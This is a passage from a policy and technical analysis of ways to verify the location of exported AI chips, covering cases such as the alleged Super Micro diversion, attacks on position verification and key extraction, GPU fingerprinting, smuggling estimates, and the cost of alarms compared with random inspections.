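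Super Micro is not a defendant, as the company pointed out in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), released on the day of the first charges. Its chief executive has argued that the men deceived the company too, and the company said in August that its current senior leaders hadn't known about the scheme. Sun's plea makes it hard to doubt that somebody diverted servers and tried to hide it. But the plea doesn't establish what Liaw, Chang or Shao knew or did, and the charges against them remain allegations.

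### What would have exposed a replica

A serial-number sticker is an operator's label in physical form, and moving it is easier than copying a device key. Avellar and Grunewald conclude from the case that inspectors should compare the credentials of the people they meet with names the company submitted in advance, check stickers for tampering, and test whether the equipment works.

Asking servers to sign a fresh challenge would have been the most damaging of these checks to the alleged scheme, because a non-working replica can't sign anything. Suppose nine tenths of the servers in a large warehouse are replicas. An inspector who tests two at random will find that both are genuine only about one time in a hundred. The inspector would need electricity at the warehouse and would have to cut each machine off from outside networks, so that it couldn't relay the challenge to a real server elsewhere.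 This is more work than reading stickers, but testing two machines would very likely reveal replicas that checking thousands of stickers had missed.

Video is a weaker remedy. Avellar and Grunewald propose live walkthroughs in which an auditor gives unpredictable instructions, such as holding up a code or opening a particular rack. For permanent cameras, they suggest using hardware certificates to prove which camera took the footage and placing each camera in view of another. The UN's weapons inspectors used remotely controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands in Iraq, and the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps some of its cameras in housings that reveal tampering.

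These precautions are mostly meant to stop a company from playing an old recording or a synthetic video. The replicas are a different problem, because an authentic video of a replica still shows what appears to be a server. The camera's certificate doesn't establish whether the object being filmed is real. Opening the machine on the auditor's instructions would help, and a signed answer from the chip would help more.

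### Lies that independent channels missed

The tankers fit the hypothesis well, because their owners could not interfere with the satellites that exposed them. The Russian use of Starlink also fits, although the network's own position records were not enough. For lorries, the police often use the recorder's internal warnings to decide where to look, and then get proof from the roadside check.

Fishing boats fit this pattern less well. Welch and colleagues found suspicious gaps in the boats' own broadcasts, which the crews controlled and had tried to use to deceive observers. A verifier who knows what honest data look like can learn something even from data that a liar controls.

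The Super Micro case is the hardest to reconcile with the hypothesis. Physical inspection is supposed to be the independent channel, and both CSET and IAPS rate it highly, but the manufacturer's auditors and a federal officer were allegedly shown replicas. The holder knew they were coming and chose what they would see, so even independent inspectors were relying on evidence the holder controlled. A surprise visit with a random sample would have been much harder to prepare for.

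The manufacturer's order books also showed a customer buying at an extraordinary rate, which no replica could disguise. Its compliance team reacted, but if the indictment is right, the warning failed because people on the selling side wanted the shipments to continue. Someone who profits from the sale may be able to interfere with a check that the device's holder can't control, which is an argument against leaving the check entirely to the exporter.

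In another prosecuted case, a simpler check worked. The Department of Justice alleges that a man named English ordered servers in October 2023 on behalf of a supposed customer in Thailand. In February 2024 the chipmaker tried to verify who would use the chips in 600 of those servers but couldn't, and the sale was never completed. English allegedly tried again that April with another Thai company and 500 servers, this time signing a certificate that named the company as the end user. That deal also failed. The check worked because the chipmaker kept asking when evidence was missing, and nobody had to locate the chips because they never left.

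All of these cases involve lies that somebody eventually discovered. A holder who deceived every channel would not appear in an indictment or newspaper story, so the record can show which channels catch liars but not what share of liars they catch. The record probably also overstates the value of satellite images, because journalists and researchers can buy them and publish what they find.

Timing checks alone wouldn't have exposed the replicas, because the missing servers were supposedly in storage and offline. Avellar and Grunewald note that an inspector can sometimes detect a problem without serial numbers, if a building plainly couldn't hold all the chips a customer has bought. But the false leases were allegedly meant to show that there was room for the chips, and a warehouse can hold far more servers than it can power.

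The indictment gave the Chip Security Act new urgency, and the House committee approved the bill a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Yet the replicas were allegedly built to pass the kind of audit the committee's text would accept. The Commerce Department could make such audits far harder to fool by requiring a random sample of chips, including those in storage, to sign a fresh challenge in front of the inspector. The audit's reliability would then depend on whether anything other than the real chip could produce the signature.

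## Whether a chip's secret key can be copied or borrowed

A fresh signature exposes a replica server only if the real chip alone can produce it, and every timing check depends on the same assumption. A fast reply shows that the key is nearby, and the verifier infers that the chip is too, because the key is supposed to exist only inside that chip. That inference fails if the holder has copied the key or if the verifier accepts an answer from another genuine chip.

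### Why a position can't be proved without a secret

*Position Based Cryptography* (Chandran, Goyal and colleagues, 2009) proved that a check that needs no secret, though preferable, cannot be secure against attackers who have devices in several places. The devices can work together to imitate a single device at the claimed position, however the verifiers design their challenges.

*Quantum Position Verification with Remote Untrusted Devices* (Kavuri, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains the problem using two verifiers, A and B, and a device that claims to be on the line between them. Suppose the line is 600 kilometres long, the device claims to be at the midpoint, and signals travel 300 kilometres per millisecond.

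1. A and B each send a random number, timed so that both numbers reach the midpoint at the same moment, which we can call time zero. An honest device would combine them using a publicly known formula and send the result both ways. Each verifier would receive it at 1 millisecond.
2. In fact nothing is at the midpoint, but two accomplices are waiting 100 kilometres on either side of it. The one nearer A receives A's number a third of a millisecond before time zero, keeps a copy and passes the number on. The one nearer B does the same with B's number.
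3. Each number reaches the other accomplice a third of a millisecond after time zero. Both accomplices now have both numbers and can compute the result.
4. Each sends the result to the nearer verifier, 200 kilometres away. It arrives at 1 millisecond, exactly on time.

The trick works at any distance. An accomplice *d* kilometres from the claimed position receives the second number *d*/300 milliseconds late, but the reply travels *d* fewer kilometres, which makes up the delay.

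Stronger encryption doesn't help. *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* (2010) points out that the theorem holds even under the usual assumption behind encryption, that some mathematical problems are too hard for attackers to solve. The colluding attackers don't have to break any encryption, because they can do every calculation that an honest device could do.

With a device key, the accomplices can't compute the signature themselves and have to wait for the real chip to answer. Kavuri and colleagues accept that keys reduce the problem, but only if the verifiers can trust the hardware that holds them. If a key leaks or somebody clones the device, the accomplices can answer without the real chip.

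The 2009 paper's theorem doesn't apply to a chip whose key nobody else has, so one co-author's summary of it is too sweeping for AI chips. Rafail Ostrovsky told IT World Canada that there were hundreds of papers on secure positioning, "but we proved none of these methods work". Kavuri and colleagues show that even without a key, the accomplices must be inside a region around the verifiers, or their replies will be late.

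Chandran and colleagues found that verifiers can do without a secret if attackers can retain only a limited part of the information the verifiers send. *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* calls this setting hard to justify in practice. According to *Position-Based Cryptography And Multiparty Communication Complexity* (2017), the proof also requires that attackers cannot compute joint functions of the data they receive. A state adversary would not be so limited.

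### Quantum position verification

The accomplices in the example succeed because each can keep a copy of a number while passing it on. Nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, such as the polarisation of a single particle of light. In quantum position verification, the device has to measure a quantum particle in a way that depends on the numbers from both verifiers. An accomplice who intercepts the particle must either measure it before knowing which measurement to make or pass it on without keeping a copy.

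Buhrman, Chandran and colleagues showed in *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* that attackers can defeat any quantum scheme for verifying location if they share an unlimited supply of entangled particles, whose measurement results are linked even when the particles are far apart. These schemes are therefore secure only against attackers with limited resources, although designers can make the required resources very large.

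Three experiments reported in 2026 show how far the technology has come:

| Experiment | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kavuri and colleagues | Verifiers 195 metres apart | Confined the device to a volume about 4.5 times smaller than a classical protocol with the same delays could |
| *Relativistic Position Verification with Coherent States* (2026) | Stations about 980 metres apart | Passed all five trials, with a verification range of 74.3 metres |
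| Kon, Bigagli and colleagues (2026), in *Loss-Tolerant Quantum Position Verification for Metropolitan Area Networks* | Device about 60 metres away | Certified the position with under 22 minutes of data |

Kavuri and colleagues' version requires the least trust in equipment. It uses a Bell test, a statistical check that only entangled particles can pass, so the verifiers don't have to trust the quantum devices. Kavuri and colleagues put the attackers' chance of success at no more than 2⁻⁶⁴, but only for attackers who shared almost no entanglement beforehand.

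Kon and colleagues, at the bank JPMorganChase and the quantum-networking company Qunnect, used only commercially available parts. Their protocol also tolerates the loss of particles in the fibre, which had been a major obstacle over longer distances. The device creates the entangled pairs and sends one particle of each pair to a verifier, who can safely ignore the rounds in which nothing arrives. For their demonstration, they assumed an attacker who repeats the same strategy in every round, and allowed such an attacker a 1% chance of passing. They expect better hardware to cut the time to under a second, and mention export controls as a possible use.

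Even if quantum position verification worked perfectly over long distances, it would not be enough for AI chips. It shows that a working quantum device is at the claimed position, but a GPU isn't a quantum device. A smuggler could leave the quantum equipment in Singapore and ship the GPU to China. The verifier would still need proof that the two were together, and the obvious way to provide it is with the GPU's own key.

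### When another genuine chip answers

A chip's holder may not need to copy a key if another chip can answer instead. Bryan Parno's 2008 paper *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* describes this problem for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a cheap security chip in many computers. A user wants to know whether a computer is safe, but malicious software on it forwards her questions to a TPM in a machine the attacker owns. That TPM is genuine, so its answers are valid, and she wrongly trusts the computer. Parno called this a cuckoo attack, after the bird that lays its eggs in other birds' nests.

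The manufacturer's certificate doesn't help the user, because it shows only that the key belongs to some genuine TPM. Timing didn't help in 2008 either, because a TPM took half a second or more to identify itself, and light could circle the Earth about four times while an average TPM computed a signature.

An attacker who owns a TPM might extract its key and give it to the malicious software in advance, so cutting the computer off from the network doesn't solve the problem. Makers designed TPMs to resist only software attacks, partly to save money. Parno therefore concluded that nobody could trust a TPM in an adversary's possession.

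AI chips face an equivalent danger if the verifier checks only that a genuine Nvidia GPU has replied. If a company in Malaysia bought 1,000 GPUs and sent 900 of them to China, the remaining 100 could answer every challenge, and all the replies would be genuine and fast. A registry that lists each chip's public key and declared location prevents this, because the verifier can challenge a particular chip and reject a signature from any other. Each of the 900 missing chips would then have to reply from China or not reply at all.

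Parno considered having the manufacturer print a fingerprint of the computer's key on its case as a barcode for the user to photograph, but noted that an attacker could replace the barcode. The brokers in the Super Micro case allegedly replaced serial-number stickers in much the same way. A registry should therefore get each key directly from the chipmaker, not from a label on the machine.

### Tying an answer to a machine or a building

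Confidential computing keeps a cloud customer's data in a protected part of the processor, where the cloud company's own software can't read it. But the attestation the customer receives shows what code is running but not where. *ProximiTEE* (Dhar, Puddu and colleagues, 2018) addresses this with a small trusted device attached to the server. The device checks that the processor answering the challenge is close by, and repeats the check periodically. Detaching the device revokes the machine's approval.

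Dhar and colleagues were the first to show experimentally that such a proximity check could be secure and reliable for Intel's SGX, an early form of this technology. They also considered an attacker who holds leaked attestation keys and can imitate a protected processor in software. To prevent this, they boot the machine from the attached device, so the imitation never runs.

*PRA-TLS* (2026) detects forwarding without an extra device. Two protected programs on the same machine can derive the same machine-specific key. One encrypts the verifier's nonce with this key, and the other has to decrypt the nonce. If somebody has forwarded the request to a different machine, the two keys don't match and the decryption fails.

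Other proposals tie the processor to a known data centre or its owner. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, combine the processor's attestation with a second one from a TPM that the cloud company has certified, and check that both describe the same machine. They tested this on Google Cloud servers with Intel processors. In Sakurai's *TEE Anchor* (2026), an organisation signs a certificate for the unique identity number of each processor it manages. Checking the certificate added about 5 milliseconds to an attestation. Intel is developing a similar signed statement of ownership, described in the draft standard *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026).

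These proposals depend on different people being honest:

| Proposal | What it ties together | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Dhar and colleagues | The processor and a device attached to the server | Whoever attached the device |
| *PRA-TLS* | The attestation and the machine that received the challenge | The processor's protection of its keys |
| Rezabek and colleagues | The processor and a certified TPM | The cloud company |
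| Sakurai | The processor and the organisation that manages it | That organisation |
| Bronk and colleagues | The processor and its owner | The owner |

Rezabek and colleagues trust the cloud company because attacking its own machines would harm its reputation more than the attack could benefit it. That is reasonable for Google, but a shell company set up to smuggle chips has no reputation to lose, and its signed statement of ownership would be no more reliable than an unverified claim. Sakurai explicitly leaves out attackers who have physical access to the organisation's own machines.

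The Proof of Cloud Alliance, which Sakurai also describes, comes closer to what export control needs. Its members keep a shared record of processors and their physical locations. They verify each machine through measures such as seeing it in person, and add it only after a majority vote. This is slow and expensive, but a false entry would require several independent organisations to be wrong or dishonest. Export officials would still need timing checks to detect a chip that had moved after being verified.

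### What vendors promise about physical attacks

All of this assumes that the processor keeps its secrets. In 2025 academic teams extracted attestation secrets from server hardware that they physically held.

The vendors replied that they had never promised to prevent this. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigations because physical attacks are outside the product's scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), published the same day, maintains Intel's similar position. Security expert Bruce Schneier objected in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is exactly the threat these products are meant to protect against. An article quoted in Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* also noted that the products come with assurances that nobody can view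 or alter the data inside.

The vendors' position is defensible for cloud computing, where servers sit in guarded buildings and the main worry is malicious software. In export control, however, the attacker may control the building and have physical access to the chips.

The researchers told SecurityWeek that their work also breaks attestation for Nvidia GPUs, because Nvidia's system relies on the protected part of the server's main processor. This suggests that a location check should require a signature from the GPU itself instead of relying on the main processor's report. The work doesn't show that anyone has extracted the device key from inside an Nvidia GPU.

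There is little reason to expect the GPU's own key to be safe in a state laboratory. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) cite an Nvidia white paper as showing that the company didn't design its confidential computing to resist advanced physical attacks. They think an adversary could extract the keys with specialised laboratory equipment. James Petrie thinks the key is very difficult to remove. That may well be true for an ordinary smuggler, but a verifier can't rely on the key withstanding advanced physical attacks when Nvidia doesn't claim that it will.

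*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls protecting the private key the main security issue for location attestation. O'Gara and colleagues similarly say that hardware checks will need robust protection against tampering, potentially by states. Neither expects existing chips to be good enough. Sakurai thinks it is unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a robust hardware fix for the processors attacked in 2025.

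### Hardware fingerprints

Tee and Happel propose identifying a GPU by its physical imperfections instead of a stored key. Manufacturing leaves tiny differences between any two GPUs of the same model. In their test program, a GPU's many processing units race to update a shared counter. The order in which they succeed varies from one GPU to another, so it serves as a fingerprint.

If each GPU had only one fingerprint, a holder could record it and replay it for ever. The program therefore starts from a seed, a number that changes the details of the race, so that each seed gives a different fingerprint. The check would work like this:

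1. Before selling a GPU, the manufacturer runs the program with many secret seeds and stores the results.
2. Later, a landmark server sends the GPU a seed that it hasn't used before.
3. The GPU runs the program and returns the fingerprint.
4. The server compares the fingerprint with the stored one and checks that it arrived in time.

Tee and Happel tested 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs from a rental service, with two seeds and ten runs per seed, for a total of 480 runs. They used eight of every ten runs to register a GPU and the other two to test whether they could recognise it. They identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time from a single run, and every time when they used the better match from two runs.

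That result is promising, but the sample is small. The statistical range for the two-run method's accuracy extends down to 98.5%, which would mean about 1,500 mistakes in one round of checks on 100,000 GPUs. A larger fleet is also more likely to contain two GPUs that look alike. In practice, the verifier would know which GPU it was challenging and wouldn't have to pick it out from all the others, but the test doesn't establish how often one GPU in a large fleet could pass for another.

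Earlier work gives some reason to think that fingerprinting can work across many devices. Laor, Mehanna and colleagues (2022), in *DRAWNAPART*, measured speed differences between the processing units of GPUs in ordinary computers and phones to show that websites could track people. They collected almost 371,000 fingerprints from more than 2,500 devices over several months. Adding the GPU fingerprint to an existing tracking method lengthened the typical time it could follow a device by up to 67%. But the tracker combined the fingerprint with other browser information, and the devices' owners weren't trying to forge anything.

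Timing is a more serious difficulty. Each run on the H200 takes about 2.9 seconds, so a 1% variation is 29 milliseconds, longer than the 26 milliseconds a round trip between Singapore and Shenzhen takes by straight fibre. To use the 13-millisecond limit, the verifier would have to know the shortest possible run time to within about half a percent. Tee and Happel acknowledge that a holder might make the program run faster, and that the scheme is secure only if nobody can simulate a GPU quickly enough to answer without the real one.

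They also list as an open question whether the fingerprints stay stable through transport, restarts, changes in temperature and years of heavy use. To register a GPU for five years of daily checks, the manufacturer would need about 1,800 seeds with eight runs for each, which would take nearly 12 hours. Chips that have already been sold would have to be registered wherever they are now, and some may already be in the wrong place.

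Fingerprints might be useful sooner for inspections, because an inspector standing beside a server doesn't need to time the answer to the millisecond. If the GPU signed correctly but its fingerprint didn't match the one on file, the inspector would have good reason to suspect that somebody had moved the key to another chip.

### Tamper-responding enclosures and key revocation

Another way to protect the key, described in the *Mechanisms* report, is an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. One version of the secure processor in the report could probably be designed and tested in less than two years, then added to existing chips. Only cooperative owners would allow this, so chips that hostile owners already have would stay unprotected. Parno says TPMs are weak because makers wanted to save money, which would matter less for a GPU that sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

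Revocation means the verifier stops accepting a key. It needs no new hardware, and in Sakurai's design the organisation that manages a machine can revoke its certificate without waiting for the processor's manufacturer. But someone first has to discover that the key is compromised. If a smuggler runs the copied key in Singapore and keeps the original chip offline in China, the verifier receives normal answers that appear to come from one chip in one place.

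An enclosure acts before an attacker extracts the key, even if nobody notices the attempt, whereas revocation works only after someone detects the theft. But mistakes are harder to undo with an enclosure, because a verifier can restore a key it revoked in error, while an enclosure that reacts to a hard knock in transit ruins an expensive chip. A less destructive design would erase only the key. The chip could still compute but would stop answering landmarks, which is enough to raise an alarm.

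Neither measure recovers a diverted chip. A state that doesn't mind the alarm can leave the enclosure shut and keep using the chip, even after the verifier revokes its key, unless the chip also needs an operating licence.

### One stolen key and a flawed design

If the verifier accepts any genuine key, a smuggler can use one stolen key to impersonate thousands of missing chips. If the verifier checks keys against a registry, the stolen key works only for the chip it came from. Sakurai makes the same point about processors, where the manufacturer's certificate ties even a stolen key to the original machine's identity number. With a registry, a smuggler would need 1,000 keys to hide 1,000 diverted GPUs, and an inspector could expose the deception by asking to see any one of those GPUs.

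A flaw in the design is more dangerous because an attacker may not have to repeat the full effort for each chip. If the flaw made keys easy to read, a state could copy the key from every chip of that model it obtained. If it exposed a secret that the chipmaker uses to certify keys, the state could create identities for chips that never existed. Checking keys against a registry of those the chipmaker issued would reveal the invented identities but not the copied keys.

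Revocation also works badly against a design flaw. The verifier can reject one stolen key with little disruption, but rejecting every key of a popular model would make all its honest owners fail the check. If a firmware update couldn't fix the flaw, the chipmaker would have to correct it in the next model. Until owners replaced the old chips, a fast and correctly signed reply from one of them would no longer show where that chip was, and the verifier would have to send inspectors.

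## What evasion would cost a state, and what the check would still catch

A flaw that exposed the keys of every chip of a given model would defeat the timing check for all of them, but few smugglers have a laboratory that could find such a flaw. A reseller buys perhaps a few hundred chips to sell at a markup. An organised ring moves thousands at a time through front companies and false paperwork. A state programme has engineers and secure buildings, and doesn't need to make a profit. A check that only a state can beat could still catch resellers and rings, so its value depends partly on who is moving the chips.

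### How chips reach China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 466,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, close to the more than 450,000 that Tavenner cites. The 90% range is 211,000 to about 1.09 million. The median estimate of their computing power is equivalent to 660,000 H100s, roughly a third of China's total.

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. On the export side, it added up the quantities in indictments and press investigations, then scaled up the total to account for undetected smuggling. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of vendors by the volume each seemed to sell. The medians were equivalent to about 530,000 and 700,000 H100s respectively, but the ranges are so wide that they were almost certain to overlap. The biggest unknown is the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI puts between 10%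 and 80%. Its model of the Chinese market builds on earlier work published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), so its estimate is not independent of the CNAS estimate of around 140,000 chips for 2024.

Public allegations alone cover chips equivalent to almost 300,000 H100s. About nine tenths of that total comes from two cases, the Super Micro servers and the chips that seem to be missing at Megaspeed. Large rings therefore account for most of the known volume, although prosecutors and journalists are also more likely to notice them. Most of the allegations remain unproven. The plea deal in a smaller case, involving a company called Hao Global, concerns 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China.

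C4ADS, which earlier mapped Russian spoofing, looked for restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese government records, trade data and company records. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, describes three routes:

- Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of much larger contracts and came through companies without credentials.
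- Traders sent 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.
- Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, and its ultimate owners may have ties to China.

The Megaspeed finding concerns the company's ownership and doesn't show where its chips went. The other two routes account for about $15 million, a tiny part of the trade Epoch AI estimates, but Kondi counted only chips that the available documents explicitly mention.

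Customs figures suggest much larger flows. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips but doesn't prove smuggling, because countries often record the same trade differently.

Nvidia no longer disputes that smuggling happens. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. He said the company stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 after inspections suggested that Megaspeed didn't want Nvidia to look at some of the boxes.

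### What resellers and rings can do about an alarm

A reseller has no practical way to make a chip in Shenzhen answer a Singapore landmark in time. Its customer can keep the chip offline, but the chip then stops reporting. An alarm wouldn't deter the vendor in Shenzhen, because selling these chips is legal in China, but it could deter the Malaysian exporter listed with the chip in a registry.

A registry could also make unlikely buyers stand out. AI Frontiers describes a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company over six months. A drug company whose thousands of AI chips never responded to a landmark would be an obvious early target for investigation.

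Smuggling rings can afford more elaborate deceptions. *Written Testimony*, which Allen gave to a House committee, cites interviews with members of eight smuggling networks, each of which provided evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. Some smugglers who learned of an upcoming inspection put copied serial numbers on other servers, much as the brokers in the Super Micro case allegedly did later. Copied serial numbers would not defeat a check that requires the chip to sign a challenge.

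A smuggling ring also has a limited budget for evasion. Epoch AI notes that smuggled hardware can resell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. On a $40,000 chip, that leaves $20,000 to $40,000 to cover bribes, shipping, profit and any technical evasion. If a check added more than that to the cost of each chip, the ring would lose money unless its customers paid more.

The timing check can't locate chips in transit, but trackers hidden in the shipments can. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that American authorities secretly put location trackers in selected shipments they considered high-risk. These trackers don't depend on the chip or the buyer's cooperation, though a careful smuggler can search the boxes for them.

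### Why a state might rent instead

Attacking the check makes sense for a state only if it has no easier way to get the computing power. Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, used Nvidia chips there to build AI models, and planned to take the models home.

Renting of this kind was generally legal. The Commerce Department decided in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud fell outside its export rules, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes cloud access as the easiest way around the limits on chips.

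In November 2026 the department narrowed that path. BIS (2026) says its new rule should prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around restrictions on American technology. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the main provisions, which took effect on 19 November:

- A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
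- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of computing power in US export rules. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates 790 million units with about 50,000 H100s, so the threshold is about 760 H100s.
- The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that operate as a linked whole.
- The rule also covers a later change of use, even if the chips were exported for an approved purpose. Data centres that already provided this much computing power to such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.
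- Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

Data centres that serve companies in the listed countries must also identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Enforcement therefore depends on knowing who a customer really is. A timing check wouldn't detect a Chinese company that rented through a front company in Singapore, or a customer that stayed below the threshold at each of several unconnected data centres.

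The rule could make location checks more important, because a buyer who can no longer rent in Malaysia has more reason to smuggle. But China also has a legal supply of chips. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to mainland China. Beijing had let some H200s in but hadn't approved large-scale imports. It doesn't seem desperate for American hardware, although the H200 is two generations old and officials may want to protect Chinese chipmakers. Tang and Tran see no sign that H200 sales have changed China's plan to build its own AI hardware.

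Some government work can't easily move to rented machines. A weapons laboratory, for example, is unlikely to run secret calculations in a Malaysian data centre whose owner could watch or disconnect it. The state programme with the most reason to smuggle is therefore probably one that needs newer chips than it can buy legally and needs to run them in a building it controls. If the check only raises an alarm and doesn't disable the chips, such a programme could run them offline without defeating the check. It would need to defeat the check only to protect the suppliers who bring in the next shipment.

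### The cost per hidden chip

Suppose a state spends a fixed amount *F* on finding a way to beat the check for one chip design, and then *c* on each chip it wants to hide. If it hides *n* chips, the average cost is

F/n + c

Suppose *F* is $100 million. That comes to $50,000 per chip if spread over 2,000 chips, which is more than many of the chips cost, but $1,000 per chip if spread over 100,000. A large programme could easily justify the research, while a small one would have to value its chips well above the market price, as a weapons laboratory might.

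For a large programme, *c* matters more than *F*. If each chip needed $30,000 of laboratory work to recover its key, hiding 100,000 chips would cost $3 billion on top of the research. If a design flaw made each key cheap to read, *c* could be close to zero. A registry helps keep *c* high because the state has to obtain a separate key for each missing chip. Nobody has published a measured value of *F* or *c* for an AI chip, so both sides are guessing at the numbers their arguments most depend on.

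### True and false alarms

Suppose a verifier monitors 100,000 chips, and smugglers have diverted 2,000 of them. The check flags 90% of the diverted chips because they answer too slowly or have stopped answering. It also flags 0.5% of the other 98,000.

If a state then hides 95% of the diverted chips, 100 remain exposed, and the check flags 90 of those.

| | No evasion | State hides 95% |
|---|---|---|
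| Diverted chips exposed to the check | 2,000 | 100 |
| True alarms | 1,800 | 90 |
| False alarms | 490 | 490 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 79% | 16% |
| Diverted chips without an alarm | 200 | 1,910 |

An investigator who follows up an alarm at random now has about a one-in-six chance of finding a diverted chip, down from almost four in five. If each took a day to clear, the 490 false alarms would occupy two investigators for about a year. Transformer describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained. The false-alarm rate could also be higher than 0.5%. At the roughly 2% that the CPV system achieved in its easier cases, there would be 1,960 false alarms.

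The figures are for one round of checks. Repeating the round would clear only the false alarms caused by temporary faults such as congestion. A permanent detour may affect every chip in a building, so 490 false alarms could have 490 separate causes or one shared cause that a phone call to a single data centre could identify.

Grouping the alarms by customer would make them more useful, though how much more would depend on where the state's failures fell as well as how many there were. Suppose the 2,000 diverted chips were bought through ten front companies, 200 by each. If the failures were spread evenly, each company would have about nine true alarms. An honest customer with 200 chips would average one false alarm, so all ten would stand out. But if the state hid every chip bought through nine of the companies and half of those bought through the tenth, the alarms would lead investigators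 only to the tenth.

Honest customers bear some of the burden of false alarms. Richard Rudometkin, whose company sells servers in Malaysia, told Martin that he supports extra safeguards but worries that the new American rules could end up "vilifying an entire region". His customers had already passed background checks and now face another layer of compliance. A location check that kept flagging them because of poor local networks would cause more resentment.

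### What random inspection adds

The 1,900 chips that the state hid from the timing check are still missing from the place where they should be. Suppose they all belonged on paper to one operator with 38,000 chips, so that 5% of its stock was missing. An inspector picks 50 of the operator's chips at random and asks to see each one sign a fresh challenge. The chance of finding at least one gap is

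1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

or about 92%. Beating the timing check doesn't reduce that figure, because the state would also have to put working chips with the right keys in front of the inspector.

Smaller gaps are harder to find. If 1% of the chips were missing, a sample of 50 would find the gap only about 39% of the time, and the inspector would need to check about 300 chips to reach 95%. Detection also depends on visiting the right site. If inspectors visited 10 of 40 sites at random each year, an operator with 5% missing would face a quarter of the 92% chance of being caught during a visit, or about 23% a year. Over four years, the chance would rise to about 65%, as long as the gap remained. That is a serious risk for an operator who expects to stay in business, but a smaller one for a front company that may close within months.

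The inspector has to draw the sample from sales records rather than from the machines on the racks, as the Megaspeed case shows. According to reporting quoted by Epoch AI, the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Ten chips picked at random from the import records would have included at least one missing chip about 99% of the time, whereas even fifty picked from the racks might all have been genuine. A missing chip could still be in storage or at another site, so the owner should get a short deadline to produce it.

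Inspectors should also visit some sites with perfect records, because a site that successfully deceived the timing check would have a perfect record too. If they visited only sites that had triggered alarms, they would miss it.

### When a lock fails and when an alarm fails

With a lock, the 490 false alarms would disable 490 compliant chips, worth about $20 million at $40,000 each. The lock could also interrupt work on many other chips, because companies train large AI models on many chips at once and often have to pause when one stops. If each of 1,000 chips had an independent 0.5% chance of a false lockout, the chance that none would stop is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than 1%. Real failures would tend to come in groups, so it is more likely that most jobs would run undisturbed while an occasional fault shut down a whole data centre. Either outcome would be unacceptable to a company that has paid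 for its chips and broken no rule.

Against ordinary smugglers, the lock does more than an alarm can, because it would disable 1,800 of the 2,000 diverted chips in the example. Against the state it would disable only 90, whereas 90 alarms could still expose the companies that supplied many of the other 1,910. A lock can produce leads too, if the verifier records each lockout. But it also gives the state a much stronger reason to pay for the research, because its chips won't work until it has defeated the lock.

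Misplaced trust in the lock could do more damage than either kind of false result. Suppose a government relied on the lock enough to permit three times as many chip sales, and smugglers continued to divert 2% of the chips. They would divert 6,000 instead of 2,000. If the lock disabled 90% of those, only 600 would work, compared with 2,000 under the original sales limit and no lock. But if a state hid 95% of the 6,000 from the lock, and the lock disabled 90% of the rest, 5,730 would work, almost three times as many as under the original limit. The government might not notice for years, because a low number of lockouts would suggest that few chips were being smuggled.

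An alarm can mislead officials in the same way if they treat its silence as proof that nothing is missing. That mistake is easier to guard against, because an alarm is meant to prompt an inspection, and random visits will sometimes find something missing when the alarm has been silent.

### Measurements that would settle the dispute

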